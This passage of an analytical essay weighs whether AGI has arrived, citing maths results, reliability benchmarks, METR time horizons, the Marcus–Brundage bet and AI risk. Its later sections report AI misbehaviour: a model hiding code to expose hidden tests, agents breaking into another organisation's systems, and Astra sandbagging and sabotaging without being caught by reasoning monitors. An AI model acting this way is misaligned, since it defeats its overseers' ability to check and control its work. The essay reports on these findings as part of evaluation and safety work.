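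Open problems in mathematics also avoid contamination, provided they really are open, because a model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems, but the mathematician who maintains the list of problems pointed out that the model had found solutions in existing papers. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) recounts this episode and a later one. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten open problems, one dating from 1999. This time it published 249 pages of manuscripts, along with formal proofs that a computer can check line by line.

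Announcements of much bigger results soon followed. In September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and that Astra then formalised and verified it. In November Mowshowitz (2026) mentioned in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers. The claimed proof was made with Anthropic's Claude and written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

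In early 2026, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, including Marcus, dismissed the AI proofs of that time, which had settled some of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The longer version of their reply argued that some Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep, and that the proofs mostly reflected fast searching and recombining of known techniques. It cited the mathematician Terence Tao for the second point.

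The point about obscurity was fair then, but it can't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians tried to prove. The point about recombination is harder to refute, partly because it's unclear what would refute it. Human mathematicians also recombine known techniques, and we don't usually count that as a failing. A better argument for Marcus's side is that mathematics is unusually easy to check, so success there is weaker evidence about work in which nobody can tell right away whether an answer is good. The results also come from several systems. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Astra can't be credited with the Navier–Stokes result, because a stronger model produced it.

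### Reliability

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, compared Astra with tests of general intelligence going back to Turing's. It concluded that no test is generally accepted and that many of the proposed ones had never been run on Astra. The results that did exist varied widely. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of research-level mathematics problems), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

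Even on easy questions, models that are usually right still make mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question, their average score was 86%. This is the multiplication problem again. If something works 97% of the time, and each try is independent, it works five times in a row about 86% of the time.

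Longer tasks give errors more chances to accumulate. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent managed 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, a large gain, though the model still fell short on most projects. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including these two, on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it sets for employees.

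METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete at a given level of reliability. It times skilled people on software tasks and fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the time people needed, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The model's 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. The gap between the two can be large. In August 2025, GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

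A model's chance of success at its 50% horizon varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks it always got right could rely on it for those. But a user often doesn't know, and has to check the work to find out.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026, after adding much longer tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If Astra succeeds at week-long tasks only half the time, which is the standard METR usually uses for its headline numbers, the tasks it does dependably are probably much shorter. A 99% horizon would be closer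 to what Marcus expects of a calculator, but METR doesn't report one because measuring it would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

These estimates have become less certain as they have grown. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the model's cheating, which included concealing code in its submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

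It is also unclear how closely such tasks resemble ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR describes its original tasks as much cleaner than real jobs, and its update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

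The competence claim was false in 2023 and is much closer to true now. It is nearly right for short questions with checkable answers, but it still overstates what the models can do in long projects. This assessment assumes that a model can be competent without being dependable.

### Marcus's tests and the bet with Brundage

In 2022 Marcus had proposed five tests to settle such questions in advance. Besides the tests involving a film, a kitchen and proofs, they included answering questions about a novel and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert. Others added money to his $100,000 offer, and the stake soon reached $500,000, but Musk still hadn't replied a week after the letter.

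Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, accepted Marcus's offer of a bet. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, from December 2024, lists the ten tasks they agreed on. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel that both men accept will judge the outcome, with wide discretion. The list includes four of the 2022 tests. Marcus and Brundage left out the kitchen test because robotics would have made the bet depend on hardware.

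Marcus and Brundage divide the tasks by difficulty:

- Four are things one might expect of an ordinary adult: following a film, following a novel, writing short biographies without inventions, and learning a new video game.
- Two need an expert: legal briefs with no invented cases, and the 10,000 lines of code.
- Four would stretch the most capable people: Pulitzer-calibre books, an Oscar-calibre screenplay, Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

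On 3 September 2026, the day of Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. This was already debatable for the task on proofs, since OpenAI had published its ten formal proofs a month earlier, and it is more debatable now that proofs have been announced for Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. The bet's test is a little different, because an AI has to convert all 20 papers that Marcus and Brundage settled on after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The papers come from different areas of mathematics and use only results that formal libraries already contain or that take little extra reading to reach. Formalising one's own proof may be easier than formalising someone else's, because one can choose a route that suits the library. Still, if the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is sound, the system that produced it could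 probably pass this test.

The terms also favour Brundage in a way that Marcus's remark obscures. The judges are to decide whether a task is feasible at modest cost, say $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks, and shouldn't count it as a failure just because nobody has tried. By that standard, ARC-AGI-3 is decent evidence on the video-game task, though its simple turn-based puzzles cover much less than "almost any new video game". The judges might even accept a great theorem as a Nobel-calibre discovery, if humans contributed little enough.

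A reader objected under the original post that the books, the screenplay and the discoveries demand more than AGI. This matters because Brundage needs eight of the ten tasks to win. A system that did everything on the list that an ordinary adult or an expert can do would complete only six, so he also needs two of the four hardest. The proofs and a scientific discovery now look like the most likely pair. Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, so their agreement doesn't imply that seven would be evidence against it.

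Forecasters recognized early that the new list was much harder than Marcus's 2022 list. On Metaculus's January 2025 page *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, they gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. On the same site, they gave AI a 96% chance of passing at least three of his five 2022 tests before 2030.

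## What each view implies for timelines and risk

If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, AGI arrived some time before October 2023, and forecasters can only ask how fast general systems will improve. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig expect gradual improvement. They cite Schaeffer and his co-authors, who found that sudden jumps in arithmetic ability mostly disappear when answers are scored on a finer scale, as a reason to doubt that superintelligent abilities could "emerge" without warning.

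Smooth improvement in a skill offers limited reassurance, because results can still change fast when a task succeeds only if every step works, as in five-digit multiplication. Breaking into a computer system is often such a task, and something like this may have happened with hacking in 2026. On an internal OpenAI test with 22 software targets, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, broke through one, and Astra, released in September, broke through ten. ARC Prize noticed a similar pattern in its games, where models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they understand the rules.

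### Have "the most important parts" arrived?

If Marcus is right, AGI has not arrived yet. He and Davis object to the essay's claim that "the most important parts" of AGI already exist, writing that "until we get to the finish line, we can't know the route."

The logic is mostly sound. Someone can know that a part is necessary before the whole thing works, but calling it one of the most important parts means comparing it with the parts still missing, and nobody has a list of those. Good engineers have made this mistake. In a 1901 lecture, Wilbur Wright divided the problem of flight into wings, power and control, and said that control was the one that mattered and the other difficulties were minor. He and his brother then built a wind tunnel because they no longer trusted the published figures for wings, and later had to work out their own theory of propellers.

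But the argument assumes that we haven't reached AGI yet, which is what the two sides disagree about. By the essay's definition, we have already reached it and know how we did. The argument also counts against Marcus and Davis's own forecast. If nobody can know what it will take to reach AGI, nobody can know that it is "at least a few paradigm shifts away", though Marcus and Davis say only that this is more likely than not.

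Their example of a missing ingredient was planning with a detailed world model, an internal record of how things are and how they change, which the system keeps up to date. They cited the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who had shown that language models were weak at planning. They also took hallucinations as a sign that the models don't maintain a consistent picture of the world.

This diagnosis held up for almost three years. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Marcus reported that the problems he had described with chess and world models were still there. In 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* named "true local effect, false world model" as the most common failure. For instance, a model would notice that pressing a button rotated an object but misunderstand the game as a whole. Astra later solved nearly all the games.

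It is hard to say whether a paradigm shift came in between, because Marcus and Davis never said what would count as one. OpenAI now trains its models with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which the ChatGPT of 2023 did not do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could call this the ordinary improvement they expected. But it changed what the models learn to do and not just their size, so it seems fairer to count it as one shift, which is still fewer than "a few".

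### Do engineers have to build symbols in?

The disagreement about world models continues an older one about symbols. A symbolic system stores knowledge as separate items and applies rules with variables, as a computer program does. Marcus argues for building this machinery into AI because it generalises. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he discussed a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, and so end in 0. Given an odd number, the network gets the last digit wrong, because none of its training examples had a 1 there. A person sees the rule immediately, and a one-line program that returns its input works for every number.

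Agüera y Arcas and Norvig answer that hand-built symbolic systems were always brittle. Words like "chair" and "red" have vague boundaries, which cause more trouble as tasks get more complex. Few inferences hold without exception. For example, "It is red, so it isn't blue" fails for a chair that is both. They think networks can learn symbols on their own, so both sides allow for symbols in AGI but disagree about whether engineers have to build them in.

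Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is some of the best public evidence on this. According to ARC Prize, Astra kept notes in an algebraic shorthand it made up during the games. One note listed three changes to make in order: "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Another recorded the turn, the player's coordinates and direction, and what the player was carrying. In a separate set-up that let it run code, Astra wrote a program for one maze game that checked its predictions against what happened.

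Marcus responded on the day of the launch. He had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, and he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product create and manipulate them. He added that nobody yet knew how robust the ability was, which he called "THE key question".

Marcus deserves some of the credit he claims, because he said that good planning would need explicit models of the world, and Astra, which plans unusually well, writes such models down. But Astra is evidence for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig on the point where the two sides disagreed. As far as outsiders know, no engineer built the notation in, and Astra scored its 99.9% in a set-up without the code-running tools. Marcus could reply that OpenAI has disclosed little about how Astra works, so it may contain a symbolic component unknown to outsiders.

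It is also unclear how much Astra's results depended on the notation. Astra scored much higher when it could keep its hidden reasoning as well as its notes, so the notes held much, but not all, of what it needed. Outsiders can't see whether the hidden reasoning was also symbolic.

The games are a weak test of robustness because their rules never change. Marcus and Davis had asked for systems that maintain world models over time. A better test would change the rules halfway through, or run for weeks.

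### Forecasts that name an ability

Forecasts are easier to compare if they name an ability instead of AGI. For example, METR's trend allows a rough forecast of when models will complete year-long software tasks half the time. If Astra already does this with week-long tasks, the task length has to grow about 50 times, or 5.6 doublings, to reach a working year. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models would get there around the middle of 2028.

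Naam found a 33-fold gap between METR's trend and OpenAI's figures for its own staff's work. That is about five doublings, so correcting for it would delay the date by only about 18 months, to the end of 2029. If the trend were slower, with each doubling taking seven months, the original date would slip to about the start of 2030, and the two corrections together would move it to about 2033. All of these dates are for success half the time, so a user who needs dependable work would have to wait longer.

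Forecasts also depend heavily on which abilities they name. The Metaculus odds for Marcus's two lists of tests, for example, are very different. Those odds predate Astra and the large mathematical results of 2026, so Brundage's chances in particular may now be better.

Someone who thinks AGI arrived in 2023 and someone who thinks it is decades away could accept all of these numbers and disagree only about which of the abilities should be called AGI.

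### What the two sides said about risk

The exchange contains little about risk. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig end their essay by asking who benefits from AGI, whom it harms, and how to share the benefits fairly. They want people to discuss these questions directly "instead of denying the reality of AGI". Marcus and Davis's reply doesn't discuss danger. But Marcus had spent much of that spring both denying AGI and discussing harm, so the denial doesn't seem to prevent the discussion.

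They wrote much more about risk elsewhere in 2023. In July, Agüera y Arcas published another essay in Noema, with Richards and two other researchers in Montreal but without Norvig. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* called extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely". It was a response to a one-sentence statement, signed by many leading researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

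They base their argument on how one species wipes out another, which is by competing for resources, overhunting or changing the environment. AI systems depend on people for electricity, metals and chips, so a superintelligence would presumably want to keep us alive until machines could run the whole economy. Building such an economy would be a long process, and they call each major step a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. They worry more about surveillance, disinformation, lost jobs and flawed AI in critical roles. A badly designed system that controlled nuclear weapons could kill millions even if it weren't intelligent.

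The point about dependence is a good one, but dependence protects people only while it lasts, and checkpoints help only if people notice the danger and can still act. Richards and colleagues are less convincing when they compare worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss outweighs everything else however unlikely it is. The loss doesn't have to be infinite to make extinction a priority, because a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. The comparison works only if the probability is tiny, and they never estimate it.

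Marcus had already reached some of the same conclusions in *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, a March 2023 post. He wrote that his immediate worry was "Mediocre AI", meaning unreliable systems that are widely used and connected to the outside world. He argued that power matters more than intelligence, since "a single idiot with the nuclear codes" could destroy the world. He also warned that criminals could use language models for fraud and propaganda, and that terrorists might do worse. He used a 1% chance of catastrophe as a thought experiment, adding that nobody knew the real figure but that it was not zero.

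Marcus signed the open letter that called for a pause in AI development but not the extinction statement, as CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reports. He told Jammot, in *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023), that he was not very concerned about extinction "at least for now", because the scenarios were not concrete. He also wanted regulation, and in US Senate testimony in May 2023 he asked for a safety review before the wide release of new models, similar to the one for new drugs.

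In 2023 Agüera y Arcas, who thought AGI was here, and Marcus, who thought it wasn't, both considered extinction a less pressing problem than the harm flawed systems could do. They disagreed about whether worrying about one hinders work on the other. Richards and colleagues argue that attention is limited, so prioritizing extinction takes effort away from present harms. Marcus thinks ranking the risks is a mistake, just as doctors should still work on sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer. He also calls today's models a "dress rehearsal" for systems that may be harder to control. Marcus seems to be right, at least about technical safeguards, because a monitor that stops an AI agent from breaking into a company's computers is useful against both kinds of risk.

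Marcus later worried about the AGI label itself. In their 2026 reply to Chen and his co-authors, Quattrociocchi and colleagues warn that overestimating AI risks "misallocating trust, responsibility, and authority", especially as science and public institutions come to rely on it. This is plausible, but people can also underrate a system. A security team that hears "it isn't AGI" may put off repairs it needs to make now.

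### The label and the danger

The word AGI once had legal consequences in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, whose changing terms Willison (2026) traces. Under one version, an independent panel had to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would last until the panel verified such a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies dropped the clause in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*.

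For judging danger, the word is much less useful. One way to see this is to put different definitions into the same sentence:

- A system that attempts almost any task in language, with some success, could cause a catastrophe.
- A system as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a person could cause a catastrophe.
- A system that is better than the typical person at virtually all cognitive tasks could cause a catastrophe.
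- A system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work could cause a catastrophe.

All four sentences are plausible, but they don't help much in assessing risk because they leave out whether the system has any particular dangerous skill, what it can connect to, and who controls it. For example, the typical person can't break into a well-protected web browser, so a system could meet the third definition without being able to do so either.

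The claim that AGI is not here is no more informative. Marcus denies that the models are AGI largely because they are unreliable, but an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need reliability. A method that works one time in ten has a 99% chance of working at least once in 44 independent tries. When the security company Irregular tested Astra on ten long hacking scenarios, Astra succeeded in 59% of its attempts on average but solved nine of the ten at least once. Similarly, in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) doesn't think Astra is AGI but thinks it could still make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete.

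A more direct approach is to measure each dangerous ability separately, as OpenAI does under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but below High for AI self-improvement. A verdict on whether GPT-5.6 is AGI couldn't convey these differences.

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model gets this rating if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

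OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main evidence. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel and told it to break in. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took full control of the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

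Other results are weaker. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but it may have learned about some of them in training. In one case it failed to exploit the intended flaw and broke in through a different one it recalled from 2024. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" critical systems is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI made that judgment itself. Still, outsiders can dispute this evidence in detail, which is hard to do with "Welcome to the AGI era".

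Risk depends on a model's safeguards and on what it tends to do, as well as on its abilities, so even a good measure of ability isn't enough to assess it. OpenAI limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities and trained it to refuse harmful requests. In tests with prompts meant to get around this training, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the time. Before Astra's release, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into another organisation's systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. Marcus had warned in 2023 of a similar kind of harm, from systems that he wouldn't call AGI but that had too much access. OpenAI later built decoy targets to see whether its models would do something similar. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

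OpenAI's monitors also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but this check became less dependable with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and includes less incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. Astra seems better behaved in ordinary use, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that reveals less in its reasoning might also collect fewer flags.

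In his post on the launch, Marcus wrote that "one really doesn't want more capability in conjunction with less monitorability". He noted that Astra also appeared easier to align, and said he didn't know why.
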